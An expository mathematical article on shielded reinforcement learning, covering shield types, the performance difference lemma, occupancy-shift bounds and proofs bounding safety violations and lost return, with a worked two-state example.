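# Shielded reinforcement learning: bounds on safety violations, shield activations and lost return

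## What a shield does and how its effects are measured

Shielding is a safety technique for reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. A shield sits between the agent and its environment, checks each action the agent proposes, and replaces those that are too dangerous. Maximising reward does not guarantee safety, either during learning or after deployment. A shield can provide a guarantee without any change to the learning algorithm, but it can also reduce the agent's reward, because dangerous actions often earn more. The theory of shielding deals with how often the shielded agent still fails, how often the shield intervenes, and how much reward is lost.

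### Decision processes, values and occupancy

The standard model is the Markov decision process. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) define it in *Reinforcement Learning* as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′|s,a) giving the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. A starting distribution d_0 gives the probability of each possible first state. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing action a in state s.

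The value of a policy is the reward it can expect, with a reward t steps away counted at γ^t of its face value:

V^π = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ], with t = 0, 1, 2, …

The weights γ^t add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon H, which is roughly the number of steps that matter. H is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. Because rewards are at most 1, values are at most H.

Safety gets a value of its own. Let c(s,a) be the probability that taking action a in state s causes a safety failure on that very step. The violation value is the expected discounted number of failures:

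C^π = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]

This is the formula for V with risk in place of reward, so the same identities hold for both. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this similarity as a reason why a cap on expected discounted cost became one of the most popular ways to state a safety requirement.

Both values depend on where the policy spends its time. The occupancy measure records this:

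d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

It is the share of discounted time that π spends taking action a in state s. The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to one. Summing over actions gives d^π(s), the share of time spent in state s. Cevher (2025), in *Lecture 3*, of a course at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, derives the link to value in a few lines. Write the reward at time t as a sum over all state-action pairs, each multiplied by an indicator that equals 1 if the agent is at that pair and 0 otherwise. Taking expectations turns each indicator into a probability. Now collect the terms belonging to one pair: r(s,a) comes out of the sum over t, and what remains is d^π(s,a)/(1−γ). Hence

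V^π = H Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a) r(s,a), and likewise C^π = H Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a) c(s,a).

Occupancy also obeys a balance equation, which often makes it easy to compute:

d^π(s) = (1−γ) d_0(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} d^π(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′)

The time spent in a state, called its occupancy, equals the part from starting there plus the part from arriving from other states. Changing the policy in one state therefore alters the occupancy of others too, which makes a shield's effect hard to infer from its individual interventions. The performance difference lemma, an identity for the value gap between two policies, addresses this difficulty.

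### The shield as a map from policies to policies

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "shield" to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, published at the AAAI conference in 2018. They took the idea from formal methods, the mathematical study of program correctness, where Bloem and others had proposed in 2015 attaching a shield to a running system to enforce safety properties from outside.

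They first express a safety rule as an automaton, a simple machine that follows the sequence of events and enters an error state as soon as an event breaks the rule. They combine it with a coarse model of the environment and treat the result as a game in which the environment plays against the agent. An algorithm finds every position from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the agent in these positions.

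One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. The inflow valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must keep its setting for three seconds after every switch. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed again, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. Checking only the next state would be too late, because the tank can overflow several steps after the valve is opened.

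The tank's shield must remember when the valve last switched. More generally, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's intended distribution over actions, and returns the distribution to execute. The function is the same for every policy, and applying it at every step turns each policy π into another policy π′. Heck and colleagues call this map from π to π′ the shield's policy transformer, and say that a shield allows a policy if the map leaves it unchanged. If a shield uses memory, one can add the memory to the state, as Alshiekh and colleagues do. The combined system is again an ordinary Markov decision process, so the formulas below use only the current state.

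Suppose the shield blocks action a in state s with probability β(s,a). For most shields this is 0 or 1, but a fallible detector may have values in between. When the shield blocks a proposal, a backup policy μ supplies the action. The policy that the environment actually meets is

π′(a|s) = π(a|s) (1 − β(s,a)) + μ(a|s) b(s), where b(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) β(s,a).

The weight b(s) on the backup policy μ must equal the probability that the shield blocks the action π proposes, so that the probabilities of π′ add up to one. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use a rule of this kind with a fixed set of blocked state-action pairs. They point out that π′ can still take a blocked action, because the shield does not check the actions μ chooses. The shield's protection is therefore limited by how safe μ is.

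Shields differ in which actions they block. The game-based construction blocks any action that could lead to failure under the worst behaviour of the environment, however unlikely. If the model is right, failure never happens and C^π′ = 0. That standard is often impossible to meet. In an example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), a drone cannot rule out every collision when other aircraft fly erratically. The paper describes probabilistic shields, which block an action only if the probability of failure within a set number of steps exceeds a threshold even with the safest possible behaviour afterwards. Wagener and colleagues instead block an action if its estimated risk exceeds that of the backup policy by more than a set margin. When a shield tolerates some risk or makes mistakes, C^π′ is positive, and the aim is to bound it.

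### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort shields by what they do to an unsafe action:

- Action replacement discards it and executes something else, which need not resemble the original. The substitute may come from a fail-safe controller, or the shield may draw it at random from the safe actions.
- Action projection executes the safe action closest to the proposal, by some measure of distance. It suits continuous actions such as forces and steering angles. In control engineering, related devices go by the name of least-restrictive safety filters.
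- Action masking removes unsafe actions from the menu before the agent chooses. With a finite set of actions, the agent's probabilities for the remaining ones are scaled up until they sum to one.

In a hypothetical example, a vehicle's policy steers left with probability 0.5, straight with 0.3 and right with 0.2, and left is unsafe. If the shield replaces left with the action of a fail-safe controller that always goes straight, the probabilities become 0.8 for straight and 0.2 for right. Projection gives the same result because straight is the safe direction nearest to left. Replacing left with a safe action chosen uniformly at random gives 0.55 for straight and 0.45 for right. Masking left gives 0.6 and 0.4, which keeps the policy's original 3:2 ratio of straight to right.

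All of these fit the formula for π′ with a suitable μ. For masking, μ is π restricted to the permitted actions. For projection, μ is the average result of projecting the blocked proposals. In both cases, the backup policy μ changes whenever π changes. Guarantees that compare the shielded agent with a backup policy of known safety require a μ that does not depend on π, such as a fixed controller that supplies the replacement actions.

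Masking happens before the agent chooses an action, while replacement and projection happen afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues called these preemptive and post-posed shielding, but later authors mostly call them pre-shielding and post-shielding. A pre-shield is simple to add to a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and Koenighofer and colleagues note that some widely used algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works even with a trained policy that has no information about the shield. In one variant from Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

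Heck and colleagues show how to convert each kind of shield into the other, so the difference is smaller than it looks. A post-shield becomes a pre-shield that allows only the choices the post-shield would leave unchanged. Converting a pre-shield into a post-shield also requires a rule for replacing choices that the pre-shield doesn't allow. The post-shield is more convenient for measuring a shield's effects because its description explicitly includes π, the policy that would have run without interference.

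### Three measured effects

All three measures compare π and π′ in the same environment from the same starting distribution, with π held fixed, so they do not cover what happens when the agent keeps learning under the shield.

The violation value C^π′, set against C^π, measures how much failure remains.

The live activation rate is the discounted share of steps on which the shield replaces an action while it is in force:

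live activation rate = Σ_s d^π′(s) b(s)

The occupancy here is that of π′, because the shield's earlier interventions have changed which states the agent visits. The rate lies between 0 and 1, whereas C is a discounted total that can be as large as H. Multiplying the rate by H gives the expected discounted number of activations, in the same units as C.

The value loss is L = V^π − V^π′, the return of the unshielded policy minus that of the shielded one. It can be negative, because a shield that prevents failures may increase the return if failure ends the run and all further reward.

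### A running example

The smallest useful example has one working state and one failed state. In the working state, the agent can go fast or slow. Going fast gives a reward of 1 and has a probability p = 0.01 of causing failure. Going slow gives a reward of 0.6 and never causes failure. The failed state is absorbing, meaning the agent never leaves it, and gives no reward. The agent incurs the cost on the transition into the failed state, so the cost of a failure on the first step is not discounted. The discount factor is 0.9.

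The unshielded policy π picks fast half the time. The shield catches each fast proposal with probability 0.9, independently at each step, and substitutes slow. It therefore blocks a proposal with probability b = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and fast still gets through on 5% of working steps. The expected reward per working step is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 without the shield and 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62 with it. The shield reduces the failure probability per working step from 0.005 to 0.0005.

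The balance equation gives the occupancy d of the working state. Without the shield, d = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.995 × d, so d = 0.1/0.1045 = 0.9569. With the shield, d = 0.1/0.10045 = 0.9955. Each value is the per-step figure multiplied by the occupancy and by H = 10.

| | Unshielded π | Shielded π′ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of going fast, per working step | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Occupancy of the working state | 0.9569 | 0.9955 |
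| Value V | 7.656 | 6.172 |
| Violation value C | 0.0478 | 0.0050 |
| Live activation rate | none | 0.448 |

The value loss is 1.483, or 19% of the unshielded return. A perfect shield would force the slow action on every step, which would reduce C to zero and give a value of exactly 6.

The live activation rate is 0.448 rather than 0.45 because the shielded agent spends a little of its discounted time in the failed state, where the shield has nothing to block. C falls by a factor of 9.6, although the risk per working step falls by a factor of 10, because the shielded agent survives longer and so has more steps on which to fail. These discrepancies are small here because failure is rare, but they grow with p. At p = 2/27, about 0.074, the longer survival makes up for the slower pace and the value loss is zero. Above that value, the shield raises the return.

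### Rates, counts and the probability of ever failing

"How often the agent fails" can mean several different numbers, and a shield that looks excellent on one may look useless on another.

In the example, the failure rate per working step is 0.005 without the shield and 0.0005 with it. Over an unlimited run, the probability of ever failing is 1 in both cases, because the same risk recurs at every step. For this reason, Koenighofer and colleagues often consider only a finite horizon, such as a mission time or a battery's life. Over 100 steps, the agent fails with probability 0.394 without the shield and 0.049 with it, a reduction by a factor of eight. Over 1,000 steps, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.394, a reduction by a factor of two and a half.

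The violation value C is a discounted count of failures, but it is also a probability when failure is absorbing, because each run then contains at most one failure. If a run fails at step T, its discounted count is γ^T, and C is the average of γ^T over runs, with zero for runs that never fail. If every run also stops with probability 1−γ after each step, whatever the agent is doing, the probability that it is still going at step T is γ^T. So C is the probability that the agent fails before this random stopping time, which arrives after H steps on average. In the example, the unshielded agent has a 4.8% chance of failing in a run that lasts ten steps on average, and the shielded agent has a 0.5% chance.

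Such a stopping time follows a geometric distribution, and *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses the same device to show that discounted and finite-horizon formulations of safe learning are equivalent when the horizon is random in this way. Wagener and colleagues prove a matching statement in the form of an average over horizons, which under the cost convention of the example reads

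C^π = (1−γ) Σ_n γ^(n−1) Pr(failure within the first n steps), with n = 1, 2, 3, …

They count a violation one step later, when the agent enters the unsafe state, so their violation values are γ times the ones here, which gives 0.0431 and 0.0045 in the example.

A small C therefore indicates a low risk of failure mainly over runs of about H steps. It also limits the risk over a fixed number of steps N. Every failure in that window has a weight of at least γ^(N−1), so the probability of failing within N steps is at most C/γ^(N−1). This bound loosens quickly as N grows. For the unshielded agent, it is 0.124 at ten steps, where the true probability is 0.049, and by 30 steps it exceeds 1 and gives no information. Assessing missions of a thousand steps requires a discount factor close to 0.999 or an analysis with a fixed horizon.

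If the agent can fail, recover and fail again, C is only a count of failures. For example, a policy that fails once in 10% of its runs and a policy that fails ten times in 1% of them both average 0.1 failures per run, ignoring discounting, but the first is ten times as likely to fail at least once in a given run. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a cap on expected cumulative cost is not equivalent to a cap on the probability of failure, although the first implies the second if the cost is chosen suitably. This implication holds because the probability of at least one failure is never larger than the expected undiscounted number of failures, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues state for runs of fixed length.

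Averages over time can mislead even more. A policy that is unsafe at one random step in every 100-step run is safe 99% of the time on average, yet it fails in every run. Per-step safety constraints, which Wachi and colleagues list among the common formulations, also allow this policy if they tolerate a 1% risk at each step. Absorbing failure and a stated horizon remove the ambiguity, because each run then contains either one failure or none.

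## The performance difference lemma

The performance difference lemma expresses the difference in return between two policies as a sum of single-action comparisons. Each comparison includes the action's long-run consequences, so the sum accounts for changes in occupancy that comparing only immediate rewards would miss.

### Statement and proof

The comparisons need values for individual states and actions. Let V^π(s) be the expected discounted reward of π from state s, so that V^π is the average of V^π(s) over the starting distribution d_0. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on:

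Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)

The advantage A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) is the gain from taking a once instead of letting π choose. In every state, the advantages of π's own choices average to zero. The lemma holds for any two policies π and π′:

V^π′ − V^π = H Σ_{s,a} d^π′(s,a) A^π(s,a)

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the lemma to bound how far their learning algorithm's final policy could be from optimal. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites their paper as one of the first to state it. Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1−γ, but their formula looks the same because the factor appears on both sides.

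For the proof, run π′ and add up the discounted changes in V^π along the way:

Σ_t γ^t [γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t)] = [γV^π(s_1) − V^π(s_0)] + [γ²V^π(s_2) − γV^π(s_1)] + …

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next. After n steps, only γ^n V^π(s_n) − V^π(s_0) remains. Values are at most H, so γ^n V^π(s_n) shrinks to zero and the whole sum equals −V^π(s_0). Mathematicians call a sum that collapses like this a telescoping sum. Its average over starting states is −V^π, so adding it to the return of π′ gives

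V^π′ − V^π = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t) + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t) ) ], with π′ choosing the actions.

Given s_t and a_t, the expected value of the inner bracket is A^π(s_t,a_t). The gap is therefore the return that π′ would earn if the advantages A^π replaced the rewards. Applying the occupancy formula to this return gives the lemma.

The course note *Performance Difference Lemma* reaches the same result by replacing π with π′ one step at a time. If π′ chooses the first action and π chooses the rest, the expected return differs from that of π by the average advantage of the first action. Letting π′ choose the second action too adds the average advantage of that action in the state that π′ has reached, discounted by γ. Continuing forever replaces π with π′ completely. The lemma combines the occupancy of π′ with the advantages of π because, at each switch, π′ has chosen all the earlier actions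 and π still chooses all the later ones.

### The lemma in the running example

A perfect shield in the running example forces the slow action on every step. The working state is worth 7.656 under π, and going slow always leads back to it. The advantage of slow is therefore

0.6 + 0.9 × 7.656 − 7.656 = 0.6 − 0.1 × 7.656 = −0.1656.

The shielded agent spends all its time in the working state, so the change in return is 10 × (−0.1656) = −1.656. This agrees with the direct calculation, 6 − 7.656. The average reward per working step falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so counting only immediate rewards would give a loss of 2 over ten steps. The advantage is smaller in magnitude than 0.2 because going slow also avoids the risk of losing all future reward.

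The imperfect shield catches 90% of fast proposals. Since π picks fast and slow equally often, the shielded agent goes fast 5% of the time and slow 95%. The equal split also means that the two actions' advantages under π must cancel, so they are +0.1656 for fast and −0.1656 for slow. The shielded agent's average advantage is therefore −0.1490. Multiplying this by the agent's occupancy of the working state, 0.9955, and by H gives −1.483, which matches the value loss computed earlier.

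### Violations

The proof works equally well with the failure probability c in place of the reward r. Write A_C^π(s,a) for the advantage in risk, the extra violation value from taking a once instead of following π. A positive advantage in risk is bad. Then

C^π′ − C^π = H Σ_{s,a} d^π′(s,a) A_C^π(s,a).

The reference policy need not be the unshielded one. Wagener and colleagues compare the shielded policy with the backup policy μ:

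C^π′ = C^μ + H Σ_{s,a} d^π′(s,a) A_C^μ(s,a)

This version suits safety proofs because the shield can limit A_C^μ for each action, and the bounds on violations under a backup policy start from this version. In the example, μ always goes slow and never fails, so C^μ = 0 and the fast action has a risk advantage A_C^μ of 0.01. The imperfect shield allows the fast action on 5% of working steps. The formula gives 10 × 0.9955 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0050, the same violation value as before.

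### Any function of the state

The telescoping argument uses only one property of V^π, that it is bounded. Any bounded function f of the state can replace it:

V^π = Σ_s d_0(s) f(s) + H Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) f(s′) − f(s) ]

Wagener and colleagues state the lemma in this general form, and *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) gives a line-by-line telescoping proof. The balance equation for occupancy offers a shorter route, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, and *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning* (2019) both take. Multiply the balance equation by f(s), sum over states and rearrange:

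0 = Σ_s d_0(s) f(s) + H Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a) [ γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) f(s′) − f(s) ]

Adding V^π = H Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a) r(s,a) completes the proof.

The square bracket in the general form is the one-step error of f, which is the reward for one step plus the discounted value of f at the next state, minus f(s). If f is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to the occupancy formula for returns. If f is the value function of another policy, the one-step error is that policy's advantage, and the formula reduces to the original lemma.

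Many shields use a safety critic, which estimates the future violation value of taking an action in a state. Averaging the critic over the backup policy's actions gives a function f of the state. Shield proofs need the general form of the lemma because this f is rarely the true violation value of any policy. A critic learned from data has errors, and designers may deliberately make it pessimistic. When there are several backup controllers, Wagener and colleagues allow the critic to use the lowest of the controllers' risk estimates for each action, which need not match the value of any single controller. In one of their experiments, with a simulated running robot, the critic is a heuristic computed from the predicted height of one of the robot's links.

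Even a poor critic gives an exact identity. Suppose that in the running example a critic puts the violation value of the working state at 0.2. No policy is that dangerous, since an agent that always goes fast has a violation value of only 0.092. Under the imperfect shield, the average one-step error in the working state is

0.0005 + 0.9 × 0.9995 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.0196.

Multiplying by 0.9955 and by H gives −0.195, and adding this to the critic's 0.2 gives the correct violation value, 0.0050. A safety proof therefore requires only an upper limit on the critic's one-step error in the states the shielded agent visits, not an accurate critic.

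The function f can also come from a model of the environment. Wagener and colleagues derive a corollary in which f is the same policy's value in a second decision process with different rewards or transitions. The one-step error then measures how much the two processes differ.

### Two directions and the data they need

Exchanging the roles of π and π′ gives a second exact formula for the same gap:

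V^π′ − V^π = −H Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a) A^π′(s,a)

This form of the lemma averages over the states that the unshielded policy visits, but uses the advantages of the shielded policy. With the perfect shield in the example, the fast action has an advantage of 1 + 0.9 × 0.99 × 6 − 6 = 0.346 relative to always going slow. The unshielded policy goes fast half the time, so its average advantage is 0.173. Multiplying this by its occupancy, 0.9569, and by −H gives −1.656 again.

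| States visited by | Advantages relative to | Result for the perfect shield |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded policy π′ | Unshielded policy π | −1.656, exact |
| Unshielded policy π | Shielded policy π′ | −1.656, exact |
| Unshielded policy π | Unshielded policy π | −1.584, approximate |

The original direction requires a record of the states the agent visits with the shield on, and an estimate of how π would have performed from those states without the shield. Shielded runs do not supply this estimate, because they do not show what would have followed a blocked action. It has to come from a simulator, earlier unshielded runs or a statistical correction.

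The reverse direction can use logs of the agent from before the shield was installed, but it also requires the value function of the shielded policy. Achiam and colleagues point out that this direction is exact but impractical for choosing among many candidate policies, because each candidate requires its own value function. A designer comparing twenty possible shields would likewise need twenty value functions.

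The approximation in the last row of the table is attractive because logs of the unshielded policy alone are enough to estimate the occupancy and advantages it requires. Achiam and colleagues use it in their training algorithm, where π is the current policy and π′ is a proposed update. It is accurate to first order for small policy changes, but it can be inaccurate for large ones because the new policy may go to states that the old one rarely visited, and the advantages there may be large. Kakade and Langford call this problem a "measure mismatch".

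### How far the visited states can shift

The error of this approximation depends on how different the two occupancies are. The usual measure is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 2 when they do not overlap. Let D be the average L1 distance between the policies' action distributions over the states that π visits:

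D = Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)|

Achiam and colleagues prove that

Σ_s |d^π′(s) − d^π(s)| ≤ γH D.

They do so by inverting matrices, but the balance equation is enough. Let P_π(s′|s) be the probability of moving from s to s′ when π chooses the action, and treat P_π as a matrix acting on distributions over states. The balance equations are then d^π = (1−γ)d_0 + γP_π d^π and d^π′ = (1−γ)d_0 + γP_π′ d^π′. Subtracting one from the other gives

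d^π′ − d^π = γP_π′(d^π′ − d^π) + γ(P_π′ − P_π)d^π.

Now take the L1 size of each side. Moving probability around with P_π′ cannot increase the L1 size of a difference, so the first term on the right contributes at most γ times the distance on the left. Collecting the two and dividing by 1−γ leaves

Σ_s |d^π′(s) − d^π(s)| ≤ γH × (L1 size of (P_π′ − P_π)d^π).

The remaining factor is at most D, because changing the action probabilities in a state by some total amount changes the next-state probabilities by at most that amount.

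The bound can be exact or loose by a factor of 100. If going fast in the running example caused certain failure, the unshielded occupancy of the working state would be 0.182, and the L1 distance from the always-slow policy would be 1.64, equal to the bound. With the actual failure probability of 0.01, the distance is 0.086 and the bound is 8.6, which is useless because the L1 distance never exceeds 2. The factor of 100 comes from the last step of the proof, which treats different actions as if they always led to different states, although fast and slow lead to the same state 99% of the time.

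The argument also works with the two policies swapped, so the average can instead run over the states that π′ visits. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) applies that version to a learning "student" whose "teacher" takes over in some states, much like a shield with a backup policy. The two action distributions differ only where the teacher takes over, so the bound shrinks as the teacher intervenes less often.

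The same holds for shields in general. If a shield blocks a share b(s) of proposals in state s and the backup policy acts instead, the action distribution changes by at most 2b(s) in L1 distance. The occupancy therefore shifts by at most 2γH times the live activation rate. This bound is informative only when the rate is below 1/(γH), or about 11% in the example.

### Why some bounds grow with H and others with H squared

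Let g(s) be the average advantage, relative to π, of the actions that π′ takes in state s. By the lemma, the return of π′ minus the return of π equals H times the average of g over the states that the shielded policy visits. If g(s) is between −ε and ε in all of those states, the return changes by at most Hε.

Suppose instead that only the average of g over the unshielded policy's states is available. Replacing one occupancy with the other causes an error of at most Hε times the L1 distance between them, and the occupancy-shift bound adds another factor of H:

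| V^π′ − V^π − H Σ_s d^π(s) g(s) | ≤ γH² ε D

Achiam and colleagues derive this bound for rewards and for safety costs. In their experiments γ is 0.995, so H is 200 and γH² is 39,800. A penalty of that size would permit only tiny policy changes, so their practical algorithm drops the penalty and limits the size of each change directly. In the running example with a perfect shield, the bound allows an error of 14.3, although no return can exceed 10 and the actual error is 0.071.

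Kakade and Langford get a second factor of H in a different way. They start with an average advantage over the states one policy visits, then convert it to the states the other policy visits using the largest ratio between the two policies' occupancies. The fraction of discounted time a policy spends in a state can be as small as 1−γ times the probability of starting there, and dividing by this fraction can multiply the result by H.

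The value loss can grow roughly with the square of H, so the squared factor in a bound does not always come from a loose proof. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step, and its shield's only backup action is to switch it off for good. The shield triggers by mistake with probability 0.001 on each step. The value loss is 0.099 with H = 10 and 9.1 with H = 100, about 92 times as much. A longer horizon gives the shield more chances to make the mistake and increases the reward lost when it does. Any bound that uses only the frequency of interventions must allow for this case.

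Xue and colleagues compare two rules for when a teacher should take over from a student. Under the first, the teacher takes over when the student's action distribution differs too much from the teacher's. The guarantee on return then has an error term that grows with H squared, because a small difference in actions may have large consequences. Under the second, the teacher takes over when the student's action would reduce the expected return by more than ε, assuming the teacher acts from then on.

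Applying the lemma with the teacher as the reference policy explains why the value-based rule does better. The average advantage is zero in states where the teacher acts and at least −ε where the student acts, so the combined policy loses at most Hε compared with the teacher. The advantages already include the long-run effects of each action, and the lemma averages them over the states the combined policy visits, so the proof needs no occupancy-shift bound.

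A bound with one factor of H improves on a bound with H² only if ε does not grow with H. Reward advantages can be as large as H, so setting the threshold ε at a fixed fraction of the maximum return makes the bound quadratic in H again. This problem does not arise for violation values when failure is absorbing, because they are then probabilities and no advantage in risk can exceed 1.

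## Bounding violations when a backup policy takes over

If some policy could keep the agent safe forever from its starting state, a perfect shield can prevent every failure. When every policy carries some risk, or the shield can only estimate the risk, a proof has to bound how much risk the agent's permitted actions add to the backup policy's risk.

### Zero violations

A perfect shield must keep the agent out of failed states and out of states from which it can no longer be sure of avoiding failure. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the remaining states using controlled-invariant sets. A set of states is controlled-invariant if some policy can keep the agent in it forever, whatever chance outcomes occur. The remaining states form Ω, the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failed state. In a state of Ω,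 an action is safe if every possible next state, however unlikely, is also in Ω. The perfect shield leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces all others with safe ones.

When there are finitely many states, an elimination procedure finds Ω. It starts with every state that is not a failure and repeatedly removes any state in which every action has some chance of leading outside the remaining set, until there are no more states to remove.

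The guarantee follows by induction. The agent starts in Ω, where every state has at least one safe action. The shield executes a safe action, so the next state is also in Ω. Therefore C^π′ = 0 for every policy π, including one that changes during training. No policy, shielded or not, can guarantee permanent safety from outside Ω.

The performance difference lemma gives the same result. If the backup policy μ chooses only safe actions, its violation value is zero throughout Ω, and every safe action has a risk advantage A_C^μ of zero. The lemma sums these advantages, so C^π′ = C^μ = 0. Every unsafe action has a positive risk advantage, because it could cause failure at once or lead to a state where no policy is perfectly safe. The perfect shield therefore blocks exactly the actions that are riskier than following the backup policy.

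In the running example, Ω contains only the working state, and the slow action is the only safe one. The perfect shield would block the fast action even if that action had a one-in-a-billion probability of failure. If the slow action had the same probability of failure, Ω would be empty and no perfect shield would exist.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their game-based shields guarantee zero violations and block no more actions than the model requires. For every blocked action, there is an environment, consistent with the model and the history so far, in which taking the action would make a violation possible whatever the agent did afterwards. If the environment does something the model rules out, the zero-violation guarantee no longer holds from then on.

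### Finding safe states in practice

The water-tank game has only 602 states, but finding the largest safe set becomes impractical for bigger problems. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Oh and colleagues put the limit of the exact method at six continuous variables.

A common alternative is to check one backup policy at a time. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines a policy's recoverable set as the states from which the policy avoids failure for a fixed time and ends in a smaller set where permanent safety is possible. A shield can permit an action only if it leads to a state in the backup policy's recoverable set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) gives the corresponding guarantee that the system stays safe if it starts inside the backup policy's invariant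 set.

This set is often smaller than Ω, so the shield may block safe actions. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated object moving in a plane and three escape manoeuvres: braking to a stop, accelerating to one side and accelerating to the other. Testing one manoeuvre certifies only the states from which that manoeuvre keeps the object safe, but a shield that tests all three can use every state from which at least one does.

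Oh and colleagues tested this kind of shield on a simulated car with more than 40 continuous observation variables. Before each step, the shield simulated the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and permitted the action if the car could still come to a stop. The car had no violations in either of two tasks, each repeated five times. A second shield used a neural network to estimate whether the state was safe, instead of running the simulation. Errors in the estimate led to some violations, but fewer than the same learning algorithm had without a shield.

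### Blocking by relative risk

Wagener and colleagues allow for unavoidable risk in SAILR, their algorithm for safe learning. Let q(s,a) be the safety critic's estimate for taking action a in state s and letting the backup policy μ act from then on, and let q(s,μ) be its average over the backup policy's own choices. With a threshold η, the shield blocks action a if

q(s,a) − q(s,μ) > η.

Many other shields block an action when its absolute risk q(s,a) is too high, which can be harmful when the backup policy is also risky. Suppose a car is sliding on ice and its backup policy is to brake. Braking at once leads to a crash with probability 0.9, while steering into the skid first reduces this to 0.3. A shield with an absolute limit of 0.05 would reject the steering and brake instead. The relative rule permits the steering because it is less risky than braking. If all actions had the same high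 risk, the relative rule would block none of them and the agent could keep trying.

### Admissible critics

The proof requires the critic's values to be consistent from one step to the next. A critic is σ-admissible if its values lie between 0 and 1 and, for every action in every state before failure,

q(s,a) + σ ≥ c(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) q(s′,μ),

where q is zero after failure. The right-hand side is the probability of failing now plus the discounted risk that the critic assigns to the next state. The critic may understate this total by at most σ. Under the cost convention of Wagener and colleagues, q, σ and η are γ times the values here.

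The exact violation value of μ satisfies the condition with σ = 0. A pessimistic critic may satisfy it too, but it breaks the condition if it overestimates the risk of a later state without also raising its estimate for the actions that lead there. Small underestimates also accumulate, so the true violation value of μ can exceed the critic's estimate by as much as Hσ.

A critic can satisfy the admissibility condition and still make the shield useless. A critic that equals 1 everywhere is admissible with σ = 0, but it gives every action the same value, so the shield blocks nothing. The shield also blocks nothing if the critic equals 0 everywhere, and σ must then be at least the highest one-step failure probability. The violation bound accounts for both defects because it includes the critic's initial estimate as well as σ.

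Wagener and colleagues describe several ways to build better critics. If the critic uses the lowest risk estimate among several backup controllers, its σ is no larger than the largest of theirs. Planning ahead also helps, because each extra step of exact look-ahead multiplies σ by γ, provided that the backup policy then picks the action with the lowest estimated risk. At γ = 0.99, halving σ takes 69 steps.

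### Proof of the violation bound

Theorem 2 of Wagener and colleagues applies to any policy π. In the notation used here, it reads

C^π′ ≤ q(d_0,μ) + H min(σ + η, 2),

where q(d_0,μ) is the average of q(s,μ) over the starting states.

The first step limits the relative risk of the actions that the shielded policy executes. A proposal that passes the shield has a relative risk of at most η. When the shield blocks a proposal, μ acts, and the relative risk of μ's choices averages to zero. If the shield blocks a share b(s) of proposals, then

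Σ_a π′(a|s) [q(s,a) − q(s,μ)] ≤ η(1 − b(s)) ≤ η.

Next, apply the general form of the performance difference lemma to the violation value, with f(s) = q(s,μ):

C^π′ = q(d_0,μ) + H Σ_{s,a} d^π′(s,a) [ c(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) q(s′,μ) − q(s,μ) ]

After failure, the square bracket is zero. Before failure, admissibility says that its first two terms add up to at most q(s,a) + σ. The bracket is therefore at most

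σ + q(s,a) − q(s,μ).

Averaging over the actions of π′ and using the first step gives at most σ + η in each state. Let w be the share of discounted time that the agent spends in states before failure. Then

C^π′ ≤ q(d_0,μ) + H(σ + η)w.

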